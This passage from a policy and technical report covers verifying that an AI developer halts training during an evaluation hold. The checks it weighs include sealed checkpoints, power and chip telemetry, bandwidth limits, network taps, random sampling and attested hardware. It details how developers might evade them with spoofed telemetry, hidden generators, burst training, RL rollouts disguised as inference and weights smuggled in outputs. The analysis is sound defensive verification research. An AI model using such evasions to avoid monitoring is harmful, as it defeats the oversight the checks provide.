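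The copy could stay at the developer's site or go to the treaty body's headquarters or a third country. Headquarters would be the worst choice for most developers, since it would put the most valuable models of several rival states in one building. For sensitive training data and user prompts, Baker and colleagues suggest short-term encrypted storage in a physically secure data centre in the owner's jurisdiction. The same approach suits a sealed checkpoint. The drives could stay in a locked container at the developer's site, with each side holding half of the decryption key. Before encryption, both sides would recalculate the commitment from the drives. They would also record a hash of the encrypted file so that an inspector could later check the drives without decrypting them.

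Someone could also resume training from the sealed copy, so it belongs on the list of declared copies. The reviewer could do without it if the agreement makes the developer bear the consequences of a lost or damaged checkpoint. It is worth keeping if reviewers expect to rerun parts of the training or repeat the evaluation, and the two sides can destroy it together once the next hold has passed.

### Tying the evaluation to the commitment

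The commitment identifies a set of files, whereas an evaluation measures answers. Someone has to show that the answers came from those files.

Evaluators on site can confirm fairly directly that they are testing the recorded checkpoint. They hash the weights as the evaluation machines load them, compare the result with the recorded value, and then disconnect the machines from the rest of the network until the tests end. CoSAI advises checking a signature immediately before loading a model from disk into memory, since a file can change between the check and its use. The evaluators should also check the software around the weights, because a hidden instruction to refuse certain questions changes the results without changing the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design that does this for public grant decisions. Protected hardware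 measures the model, the program that runs it and the standing instructions, and a verifier compares the measurement with approved hashes in a public log.

Evaluators often test a converted copy of the checkpoint, for example one in 16-bit format when the run keeps 32-bit weights. The copy has a different hash, so the record must link the two. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that creates this link. Protected hardware converts the model and signs a statement that the copy with one hash came from the model with the other. For the audit, the developer sends in the encrypted copy and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tests, so neither has to show theirs to the other. The hardware hashes both, runs the tests in isolation, and signs a result tied to the hashes. The signed result goes into a public log.

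Schnabl and colleagues tested the system on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits each. These take up about 4 GB, 1/200 the size of the reference run's weights. The protected machine produced 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary AI chip running the 16-bit model produced 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. The compressed model answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version. Even an honest conversion can therefore change what the evaluators measure, so they should test the format the developer intends to use or adjust their pass marks for the lower accuracy.

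The prototype ran on general-purpose processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected AI chips could cut the slowdown to about a factor of five. But they say the protection covers only one chip at a time, and the reference model needs at least eleven. The one-chip limit may have eased since. Scher and Thiergart add that Nvidia did not design its protected mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state could attempt on machines in its own building.

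The commitment gives evaluators almost no protection if they have only remote access, meaning they send questions to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can recognise their accounts and send their questions to a weaker model, or to a copy of the approved one with extra training in refusing dangerous requests. The checkpoint in storage will still match its hash, and the restart will look correct. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that outside evaluations rested almost entirely on trust that the developer wasn't acting adversarially. They also noted that developers often changed a model between outside testing and release, so a mismatch need not be deliberate.

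A reviewer who can make even one brief site visit can fix much of this. The evaluators record every question, answer and random seed during the remote tests. Later, under supervision, a machine loads the committed weights and reruns a random sample. If another model had produced 5% of the answers, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The comparison works only if the same weights reliably give the same answers, and they may not, because chips can add numbers in varying order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles and think each can be removed, for instance by using whole-number arithmetic and rerunning entire batches of questions together. A slightly altered model may still give the same text as the original on many questions, so the evaluators should also record the probabilities the model assigned to each token. Public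 servers don't always provide these, so the agreement would have to require them.

Evaluators who fine-tune a copy create a model with a new hash. They should record that model as a descendant of the committed checkpoint, along with the examples they used. The final approval should name C itself, because a version name such as "the June model" could refer to several sets of weights.

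## Reading power and chip activity to confirm that a cluster is idle

Once the developer has recorded the checkpoint, the declared cluster should be idle, apart from the machines set aside for the evaluators. The reviewer needs evidence of this for every hour of the hold, including nights when no inspector is on site. Training chips draw more power, give off more heat and exchange more data than idle chips, and the reviewer can log all of this without seeing the developer's code or weights.

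### What the reviewer can measure

| Reading | What it should show when the cluster is idle | How the developer could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the site's grid feed | A low, steady level | Run some racks from a generator or battery behind the meter |
| Power at each rack | The idle draw of the servers in it | Bring in a second power cable |
| Power, utilization and memory use, as the chips report them | Low power, no activity, empty memory | Return invented or old values in software |
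| Network traffic between servers | Almost none | Leave some links out of the log |
| Heat that the cooling system removes | About as much heat as the idle servers produce | Carry some of the heat away by another route |

The easiest readings to collect come from the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, logged nine of them once a second through Nvidia's standard management software, including power draw, temperature, clock speeds, utilization and memory in use. Logging them doesn't slow the chips or expose weights and training data. But the readings pass through software that the developer controls, so an engineer with full access to the machine could alter them or replay readings recorded while the chips were idle. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings at the source, signs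 them on the way to the reviewer, and checks that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that a well-resourced operator can modify current chips. Instead of reading the chip's own counters, it proposes giving the chip tasks and timing them, because a chip that is also busy with another job responds more slowly. The reviewer still has to run a program on the developer's machines.

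A meter that the reviewer owns removes most of the risk of falsified power readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes that the reviewer installs a tamper-evident meter, such as a clamp around an input cable. If seals and inspections protect the meter, the developer can still change the load behind it but can't falsify its readings.

The reviewer then has to decide where to put the meters. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, whereas metering each chip precisely could mean redesigning the servers to fit a sensor between every chip and its power supply. Metering each rack is a compromise, and with four servers to a rack, the reference cluster would need 512 meters.

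Power readings and chip activity reports work best together. If every chip in a rack reports that it is idle but the rack's meter shows several times the idle power draw, either the chips' reports are wrong or something else in the rack is running. Rahman and Tajdari did a small version of this check on a desktop computer, comparing the chip's reported power with readings from a plug-in meter for 49 workloads.

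Network and cooling readings are useful mainly as a cross-check. A job that fits inside one eight-chip server sends almost nothing over the network between servers, so a quiet network doesn't prove that the chips are idle. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling data could reveal racks running on an unmetered generator. But heat readings respond slowly, and weather affects the cooling system.

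### How power changes during training, interruptions and idling

Large training runs have a distinctive power pattern. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes it from production data because it had become a problem for electricity grids. Each chip first computes on its own share of the batch and draws close to its maximum power. While the chips then exchange their results, the draw can fall close to the idle level. All the chips do this in lockstep, so the swings add up and can reach tens of megawatts in one data centre. In the job that Choukse and colleagues measured, on racks of H100 servers, most of the fluctuation fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

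*EasyRider* (2026), a design for a rack power supply, puts the drop for an H100 at 80%, from 700 W to about 140 W. On the reference cluster, the power draw of the chips alone would therefore swing by about 9 MW. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the same square wave at a much smaller scale, in eight servers training a 70-billion-weight Llama model. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that the same synchronized step also appears at the rack power units, the substation and the grid connection.

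Training clusters also fall to near-idle power for ordinary reasons, such as saving a checkpoint or recovering from a fault. *AI Load Dynamics* (2025) recorded sudden drops from peak to near idle when a small GPT-2 model saved checkpoints, and notes that a chip with no job may draw significantly less power than one pausing between bursts of work. The length of a drop is better evidence of a pause than its depth. The reference run lost less than 10% of a 54-day stretch to 466 interruptions, or at most 17 minutes per interruption on average. An hour of low power is therefore unusual, and a full day is very unlikely to be a routine restart. The reviewer can also compare the time when power fell and stayed low with the time the developer declared for the last training step.

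A missing wave doesn't prove that training has stopped, because operators have started to smooth these power swings to protect the grid. Choukse and colleagues tested software that gives the chips pointless arithmetic whenever their activity drops, and a setting on newer Nvidia chips that keeps power draw above a chosen minimum, which can be as high as 90% of the maximum. They also simulated rack batteries that charge during communication and discharge during computation. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a software smoother completely removed the training swings on a region-scale cluster.

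Average power matters more than power swings when testing whether a cluster is idle. Smoothing the swings with pointless arithmetic or power floors raises the average, and a battery that only flattens the swings doesn't lower it. The agreement should still require the developer to turn smoothing off during the hold, because a chip kept at 90% of its maximum power looks busy whether or not it is training.

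### How well a power trace identifies training

Several research groups have tried to detect training from readings like these. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip, and trained a classifier to tell training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training samples. They then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and retraining the classifier on them. When an attacker who had studied the previous version of the classifier devised new disguises, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of the disguised training. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of it on machines with up to eight data-centre chips.

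*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 study for the machine-learning conference ICML, used a stricter design. Its verifier learned only from power traces of Llama models in training, then measured how far each new trace lay from them. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, came out close. Inference and the training of an image model, ResNet-50, lay further away, while the training of BERT, an older kind of language model, lay near the boundary. The main limit of the result is that the traces came from a single chip under controlled conditions. In a cluster, power draw swings widely because chips wait for one another, which a single chip never does. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training rhythm changed the power draw of one busy A100 chip by only about 0.4%. The result therefore shows that training has a recognisable pattern even without the large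 swings, which are the strongest clue, but it doesn't show how the method would perform on thousands of chips.

A third approach is to measure the chip's supply current from outside. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used five-second recordings from an H200 chip, 930 of ordinary workloads and 680 of deliberately disguised ones. The probe took ten million readings a second and, according to Kimpson and colleagues, separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. Each chip would need a probe on its power cables, which would be impractical for a cluster of 16,384 chips. Developers may also object to fast measurements close to a chip because these could reveal a model's design. Rahman and Tajdari cite research that recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a power cable.

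Kimpson and colleagues studied detection with a single meter for a whole facility, the case closest to a reviewer's position. The meter picks up the rhythm of the training steps, but it drifts because one slow chip can delay all the others. They used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a drifting tone through noise. In simulations with no attempt to hide the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second cut detection to about a third, because the peaks and troughs cancelled out.

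They also simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective. The strongest version hid up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the detection method still caught 87% of the runs over a full day. In a small training test, training with this variation needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

All the power data in that study were simulated, and the researchers built the inference part of the simulation themselves and had not checked it against real measurements. They searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The reference run's largest step takes about six seconds (0.17 cycles per second), so the search would have to extend to slower rhythms. Kimpson and colleagues say this is possible by analysing longer stretches of the recording at a time.

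### Why an idle test is easier than measuring training

When a cluster is supposed to be idle during a pause, any sustained load outside the evaluation machines needs an explanation, whatever its pattern over time. The reviewer doesn't need to show that the load is training. Measuring how much a cluster has trained is much harder, because the reviewer has to convert energy into arithmetic operations.

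A small experiment on two Nvidia V100 chips gives an idea of the error. An estimator that used the chips' power, memory and data-transfer readings, without access to the code, had a median error of 10.4% across 88 training configurations. When the experimenter tried to deceive it, the strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. On two weeks of full-speed training, a 10.4% error would equal about a day and a half, and a 41% error nearly six days. These figures may not carry over to a real cluster, because the chips were several generations old, the training text was random, and one person played both attacker and defender.

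*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the assumptions a reviewer has to make about how much energy each operation takes, in both the declared work and any hidden work, and how much the rest of the equipment uses. Energy per operation varies with the chip, its firmware and its cooling, so a value measured on the reviewer's own machines may be wrong for the developer's. People also disagree about what to count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that training data written by other models and frequent model updates blur the boundaries of a training run. An idle test avoids both problems because the expected amount of computation is zero.

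### A hidden job on 1% of the reference cluster

If the developer kept 1% of the reference cluster running during a 30-day hold, those 164 chips would draw about 115 kW at 700 W each. The developer would gain the equivalent of about 0.3 days of full-speed training, or less than half a percent of the whole run.

This is hardly worth the risk for pre-training, but it is a more serious concern for fine-tuning. In 30 days the 164 chips could train on about 70 billion tokens, seven times the large fine-tuning set described earlier. Their combined memory of 13 TB is more than three times the size of the full training state, so the job would fit in memory.

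The reviewer has to spot this load against the idle draw of everything else. At 140 W each, the reference cluster's idle chips would draw about 2.3 MW, though this may be an overestimate, since a chip with no job can draw less. If the processors, fans, network equipment and cooling draw another 2.3 MW, the site feed would read about 4.6 MW. The hidden job would raise this by only 92 kW, or 2%, because its 164 chips would draw 23 kW even when idle.

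Under these assumptions, each chip that starts training adds 560 W, which is twice the idle draw per chip of the whole site. The smallest share of the cluster that stands out is therefore

f = δ / 2

where δ is the uncertainty in the idle reading, as a fraction of that reading.

| Uncertainty in the idle reading | Smallest job that stands out | Training it could gain in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 41 chips | 1.8 hours at full speed |
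| 1% | 82 chips | 3.6 hours |
| 2% | 164 chips | 7.2 hours |
| 10% | 819 chips | 1.5 days |

A site meter accurate to 0.5% of its reading would thus reveal the 164 chips if the rest of the site's draw varied by less than about 1.5%. Manufacturers often state accuracy as a percentage of full scale, the largest value a meter can show, so the reviewer should check which figure they quote. On a feed built for 20 MW, an error of 1% of full scale is 200 kW, twice the hidden load. A constant error, however, cancels out when the reviewer compares readings from the same meter on different days.

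Changes in the weather limit this check more than meter error does. If cooling takes 10% more of the site's power on a hot afternoon than at night, the difference could hide a job running on several hundred chips. The reviewer could meter the cooling separately, although Baker and colleagues warn that subtracting other equipment's power adds error.

Rack meters avoid most of this. Under the same assumptions, a rack of four idle servers draws at most about 9 kW, and would draw about 27 kW if all its chips were training. Even if the developer spread the job so that no rack held more than one busy chip, each affected rack's power draw would rise by about 6%, and the job would slow down because all communication between chips would cross the network.

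The developer could also use the whole cluster in short bursts. Running every chip for 36 seconds each hour, enough for six steps, gives the same 1%. An hourly average would rise by only 92 kW, while a reading every ten seconds would jump by about 9 MW. The meters should therefore report at least every few seconds, though an idle test doesn't need the two readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues require to follow a training rhythm.

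Running the hidden job on another source of power is a simpler way to cheat. A 100 kW diesel generator could supply it, and many data centres have backup generators that can power the whole site. A battery would have to store about 66 MWh to hide the job for 30 days. The reviewer should meter the generators and batteries as well as the grid feed. Rack meters would measure the load whatever its source.

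A developer who expects the hold could also inflate the idle reading in advance by leaving 92 kW of unnecessary equipment running, then replace that load with training once the reviewer has accepted the baseline. To prevent this, the reviewer could have the racks switched off one group at a time on the first day and note how far the reading falls each time. If the developer agrees, leaving the servers off for the whole hold would be better, because it would remove most of the baseline and clear the chips' memory, which loses its contents without power.

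### False alarms and gaps in the record

An idle cluster still has bursts of activity. Engineers replace faulty chips and test the new ones at full load, install software, and run diagnostics to prepare for the restart. Testing one eight-chip server adds about 4.5 kW, which is too little to notice on a site meter but would raise the reading on a rack meter by about half. The agreement could let the developer announce such work in advance, giving the rack and the time, and could limit how long the work lasts. An unannounced rise would then lead to questions or a visit.

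The evaluation machines need their own meters. If the evaluators use 1,600 chips, those chips could draw about ten times as much power as the hidden job, and their draw would change whenever a test began or ended.

Automatic pattern detectors would raise many more false alarms. A rate of 1% per five-minute recording means about 86 alarms in 30 days, even if nobody trains anything. To reduce false alarms, Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence from successive recordings, and in their simulations this method raised a false alarm in about 0.15% of day-long runs. With its 3% error rate, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would flag about 500 chips at any moment on the reference cluster. The real number may be much lower, because an idle chip is probably easier to classify than a busy one. But Rahman and Tajdari included only 34 recordings of idle chips and didn't set out to test an idle cluster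 of this size.

Gaps in the record can hide more training than meter errors can. A 30-day record that is 99% complete is missing 7.2 hours, and training at full speed during those hours would gain as much as running the 164 chips for the whole month. Such a record is no better than one from a meter that can't detect 1% of the cluster.

Some gaps are inevitable because meters fail and networks drop data. Two independent meters on each feed, with batteries and local storage, would make it unlikely that both lose the same hour. The meters should sign and number their readings so that nobody can delete readings or insert old ones unnoticed. Where a gap remains, the reviewer can check other evidence from those hours, such as the cooling log or the electricity company's own meter. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Those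 intervals are too coarse to detect 164 chips, but the whole cluster returning to full load for an hour would stand out.

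## Checking a cluster that keeps running other work during the hold

Many developers will not accept an idle cluster, because leaving the chips idle wastes millions of dollars and customers still need the older models. If the agreement allows other work to continue, the chips draw power around the clock, so the reviewer can no longer treat every load as suspect.

If the cluster keeps running other work, power readings alone are weak evidence that training has stopped. Scher and Thiergart suppose, for illustration, that chips run at 40% of their capacity in training and 20% in inference. A developer could disguise training as inference by slowing it to match, which would only double the training time. Finer readings help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector on a single H200 chip. The detector had learned only what the declared work looked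 like, and it caught all 188 episodes of training slotted between declared inference, usually within about three seconds. But the developer's own chips supply the recordings it learns from. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector raised no alarm for training that ran alongside inference.

Other methods give more direct evidence of what the chips are doing. They work best against large-scale pre-training and worst against RL.

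### Why reinforcement learning is the hard case

In many RL runs, inference and scoring before each weight update take up most of the computing. A server generating attempts for training can run the same program on the same weights as a server answering customers, and then the two differ only in the questions they receive and where the answers go.

A developer could therefore gather attempts throughout the hold while running a real service for customers. Scher and Thiergart cite a speed of about 1,000 tokens per second for 16 chips running the reference model. At that speed, a tenth of the reference cluster would generate about 120 billion tokens in two weeks. The developer could also pose as its own customer, so that the attempts left the building as ordinary answers. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that the cost of training might shift towards inference that produces training data. A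 ban on weight updates would achieve less as that shift progressed.

The agreement can simplify the review by confining the held model to the evaluation machines and letting customers use only models released before the hold. The reviewer then has to determine which weights each server loads, which is easier than judging why someone asked the model a question. The developer could still collect attempts from an older model, but those attempts would usually be less useful for training the new one.

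### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

Large-scale training needs fast links between chips, while serving a model mostly doesn't. The reference run worked largely in groups of 128 chips. Each group processed its own share of the text, and after every step the groups exchanged and averaged their proposed changes to the weights. These changes take up as much space as the weights. Scher and Thiergart calculate that each group would send and receive about 810 GB per step, or 131 GB per second in each direction. A group serving the finished model only receives questions and sends answers, which they estimate takes no more than 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less.

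A bandwidth limit exploits this gap by using special network equipment that lets very little data pass between groups of chips, while the chips within each group keep their fast links to one another. Inspectors and cameras can check the equipment without seeing any code or weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second in each direction.

Scher and Thiergart set the limit that low because developers have found ways to train with less communication. In some methods, each group trains separately for a hundred steps or more before exchanging results, and others compress the exchanged data about a hundredfold. If both savings combined fully, training would need 13 MB per second, and the limit would still slow it down about a hundredfold. A developer could also split a model's layers among the groups, which would pass intermediate results to each other. Scher and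 Thiergart estimate that this would run about 2,000 times slower than the reference run, even with another hundredfold saving.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea under Scher's supervision on four A100 chips in two machines. Training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 KB. They then tried to hide training by letting each machine train alone for 500 steps between exchanges. This cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still caused a clearly visible burst of 150 to 200 MB per second.

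They propose a cap of 1 MB per second, eight times the limit that Scher and Thiergart suggest. They measured image generation at up to about 700 KB per second, so a developer that serves images would need a higher limit or separate rules.

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that suitable equipment would take less than two years to develop. A crude version needs no development, because inspectors can unplug the cables between groups. The version Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested ran as software on the monitored machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". It also took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts. They report that the hardware firm Amodo has built a prototype limiter that runs on separate network processors.

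The main weakness is that a limit between groups doesn't prevent training within a group. A group of 128 H100 chips has about 10 TB of memory, more than twice the size of the reference run's training state. In two weeks it could train on about 25 billion tokens, two and a half times the large fine-tuning set described earlier. Groups of 16 chips could hold the weights but not the full training state. However, they would serve customers less efficiently and could still train an adapter.

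The bandwidth limit also has to be lifted occasionally, because loading the reference model at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed for a short time, perhaps every 48 hours. Groups could use that time to exchange training results after about 28,000 steps of separate training. This would probably work badly, since quality had already suffered at 500 steps in tests on a model with 1.1 billion weights. The reviewer can prevent these exchanges by letting only declared weights in and nothing out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server that the reviewer trusts, which checks them before passing them on.

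A bandwidth limit barely affects how fast a cluster can gather RL attempts, because the attempts are text. It does slow the rest of an RL run, because sending updated weights to every group would take 75 days each time. But a 1 GB adapter file would get through in just over two hours. The limit also can't show which model a group is serving.

### Recording traffic and re-running declared jobs

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable without disrupting it. With taps on every link into a data centre, a reviewer could hold the developer to a complete record of its traffic and test parts of that record later. No developer would hand over the traffic itself, so Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway device that gives the reviewer only hashes of it (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026).

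All traffic passes through the device, which hashes it and sends the hashes to the reviewer, while the developer stores the originals. An optical splitter on the reviewer's cable gives the developer a copy of everything sent, so the developer can confirm that it contains only hashes. To remove places where the developer could hide messages, the device overwrites spare fields in each packet with random numbers that the two sides generate together. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries less information. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

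After the traffic has passed, the reviewer picks hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching originals. Someone then has to rerun the declared job and compare the outputs without showing the reviewer the model or the customers' questions. Most designs give this work to a data centre that both sides trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes one that the parties build, maintain and secure together, and in which neither can read the other's data. The developer brings its encrypted model and records, the reviewer brings its tests, and only the results leave.

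This data centre could be small. At the speed given above, 16 chips could rewrite 3,200 answers of 1,000 tokens each in under an hour. Exact re-runs may need more chips, because they would have to repeat whole batches of questions. Trust is a much bigger problem than size, and Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the chips inside need not be trustworthy if taps control everything that enters and leaves.

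A re-run also needs to give the same answer as the original. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on a large model that always chose its most likely token, gave 80 different outputs. Its method fixes the random seed used to choose each token, which leaves the developer very little freedom to vary the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a related check that runs on a separate server. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this check left less than 0.5% of the information in the outputs available for hidden messages.

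Even that remainder matters on a large cluster. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips running at full speed could be used to smuggle out about 40 megabits per second hidden in ordinary answers, enough to move a 1 TB model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the reference cluster would need about 23 days to send its 810 GB of weights, longer than a two-week hold, but only about 40 minutes to send a 1 GB adapter.

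Taps at the edge of the building can reveal results leaving the data centre, but a developer who trains in secret during a hold can leave the new weights on a disk and use them after approval. The reviewer therefore also needs taps inside the building. Taps on the storage network show which weights the servers load and save, and taps on the links between servers can capture the exchanges that training depends on.

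Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and optical taps inside would cost 0.2 to 1.5%. The inside taps would probably have to record random samples because traffic is so heavy. Copper cables, which are common within racks, are much harder to tap. Equipment makers would have to cooperate, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing. A developer could therefore try to keep a hidden job within one rack. Four H100 servers together have 2.6 TB of memory, which is less than the reference run's training state but enough to train an adapter.

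A correct re-run shows that a server did the declared job, but not that it did nothing else, so the reviewer also has to add up the chip time. If re-runs show that the declared jobs needed only 95% of the available chip time over two weeks, the missing 5% would be enough for about 17 hours of training on the whole reference cluster. The reviewer needs its own estimate of how fast a well-tuned server does each job, because a developer could declare a slow version of a job, run a faster one, and use the time saved for other work.

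### How many chips or jobs to check

Re-running every job would double the cost of the work, so the reviewer checks a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips do barred work, one random check misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one such chip is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the chips do barred work, a random sample of 29 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9^29, or about 0.047. The same formula applies to jobs or traffic records.

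| Share of the reference cluster doing barred work | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (1,638 chips) | 29 | 44 |
| 1% (164 chips) | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% (16 chips) | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of barred work and hardly at all on the size of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues give a similar figure for traffic: 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting that affects 0.1% of records. Slightly fewer checks are enough on a real cluster, because the reviewer doesn't check the same chip twice.

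The formula assumes that the sample comes from a complete list of chips. Chips that the developer never declared, or that the agreement exempts, can't be in the sample, however large it is.

It also assumes that each check is independent. Training jobs occupy whole servers, so an inspector who examines all 32 chips in four servers has made only four independent checks. If barred work fills 10% of the servers, the inspector has a 34% chance of catching it, compared with more than 95% if the 32 chips were each in a different server.

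The developer must not be able to change the evidence after it learns which chips the reviewer chose. An engineer with an hour's notice can stop a job and clear the memory. Logs hashed before the reviewer chooses don't have this problem, which is a strong reason to check them instead of live activity.

The formula assumes that checking a chip running barred work always detects it. If checks detect barred work only half the time, the reviewer needs to check 59 chips instead of 29 for the 10% case. A test that wrongly flags 1% of chips doing only permitted work would also produce about three false alarms in 299 checks, each of which needs an investigation.

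For RL, this last assumption is the weakest. If the developer declares a server that writes attempts at RL tasks as customer service, a re-run will still match the declaration. The trusted data centre could examine the questions for signs of an RL task set, but real customers also ask for code and mathematics.

### Chips that log their own memory

Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that chips produce such logs themselves. The firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It would also hash the copy and keep the hash where the developer can't alter it. The moments have to be random because the developer could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each one.

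Inspectors would later choose chips at random and inspect them either on site or at a neutral place where the servers have been shipped. They would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer would have to account for every hash by producing the record of the training that led to those weights, and the two sides would test that record by repeating parts of the training.

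A chip provides evidence only if it made a log during the period in question, so Shavit's formula multiplies the share of chips by the probability of at least one log. With an average of one log every ten days, that probability is 95% over a month but only 75% over a two-week hold. For the 10% case, the two-week hold raises the sample from 29 chips to 39. Logging once a day would remove nearly all of this increase but would cause more interruptions.

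Shavit also calculated that a worldwide regime would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year to find a run that used 10^25 operations beyond the permitted limit, if the world had ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Checking a hold would be simpler than the case Shavit designed for in that the reviewer doesn't need to repeat any training. A server that only answers questions has the same weights in every log, so the reviewer can compare their hashes with those of the declared model. If the server had been training, the hashes would not match. This works only if the declaration specifies how the model is divided among the chips.

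This method is weakest at finding the weights in memory, because different programs store them in different places and a developer could try to keep a second model where the firmware doesn't look. Shavit suggested logging the program as well, or having a trusted server approve each program before it runs. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed a version of this problem as unsolved, namely how to establish what a program does and where its model and data are stored when the developer may have disguised them. Older chips may lack the security features that the logging firmware needs, and Shavit expected that some chips would have to stay exempt because they do work other than AI.

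The proposal has been influential, but no chip on sale appears to include such logging. Much of the work since 2023 has been on external devices such as taps, because these can be added to a cluster without the chip maker's help. Taps still use Shavit's central idea of committing to evidence first and letting an inspector test a random part of it later.

### Secure chips and guarantee processors

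Protected hardware that can tie an evaluation to the recorded checkpoint could also attest to a server's everyday work. Some recent AI chips have this feature, which their makers call confidential computing. During a hold, each server could produce an attestation identifying the inference program it is running and the hash of the weights it is using. The reviewer would need an attestation from every declared chip, and the developer would have to switch off any chip that can't produce one.

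Rival states may not believe the statements. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it, so a government that distrusts the maker can't rule out a hidden back door. New security features designed into chips would raise the same problem, and it would take several years to get enough of the new chips into use.

A guarantee processor is a separate chip that sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. In the designs that Scher and Thiergart describe, it could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. It would combine a memory log with a bandwidth limit, and could be built with older technology that is easier to inspect. The enclosure could destroy the AI chip if someone tried to open it.

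Estimates of when guarantee processors could be ready differ widely. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists guarantee processors among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by about 4 more years for wide use. The longer estimate covers mechanisms that chip firms would build into new chips, which explains part of the difference. Ansari also notes that no published work addresses how much passing all of a chip's data through a second processor would slow the chip, and that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure.

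The cheapest option would be to use the counters that H100 chips already have for operations, memory access and data transfer. Ansari rates this as the weakest choice against a determined opponent, because the counters were designed for debugging.

Attestation can show that a server ran the approved program on the approved weights, and a reviewer who knows the program can see whether it stores scored attempts. But attestation also has limits for RL, because it can't show what a customer does with the model's answers afterwards.

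### How soon such a scheme could exist

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot verify rules on AI in data centres today but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. They rate such rules as verifiable after five years of work. Their plan needs single-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and the jointly run data centre for re-runs. The commitments could come from confidential computing, network devices or both. Using both would prevent a flaw in one from defeating the whole scheme. They think external devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy.

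The plan was tested against deliberately pessimistic assumptions, namely that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that better algorithms quickly reduce the computing needed, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI on secret data, and that treaties may have to cover even those uses. A plan that holds up under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

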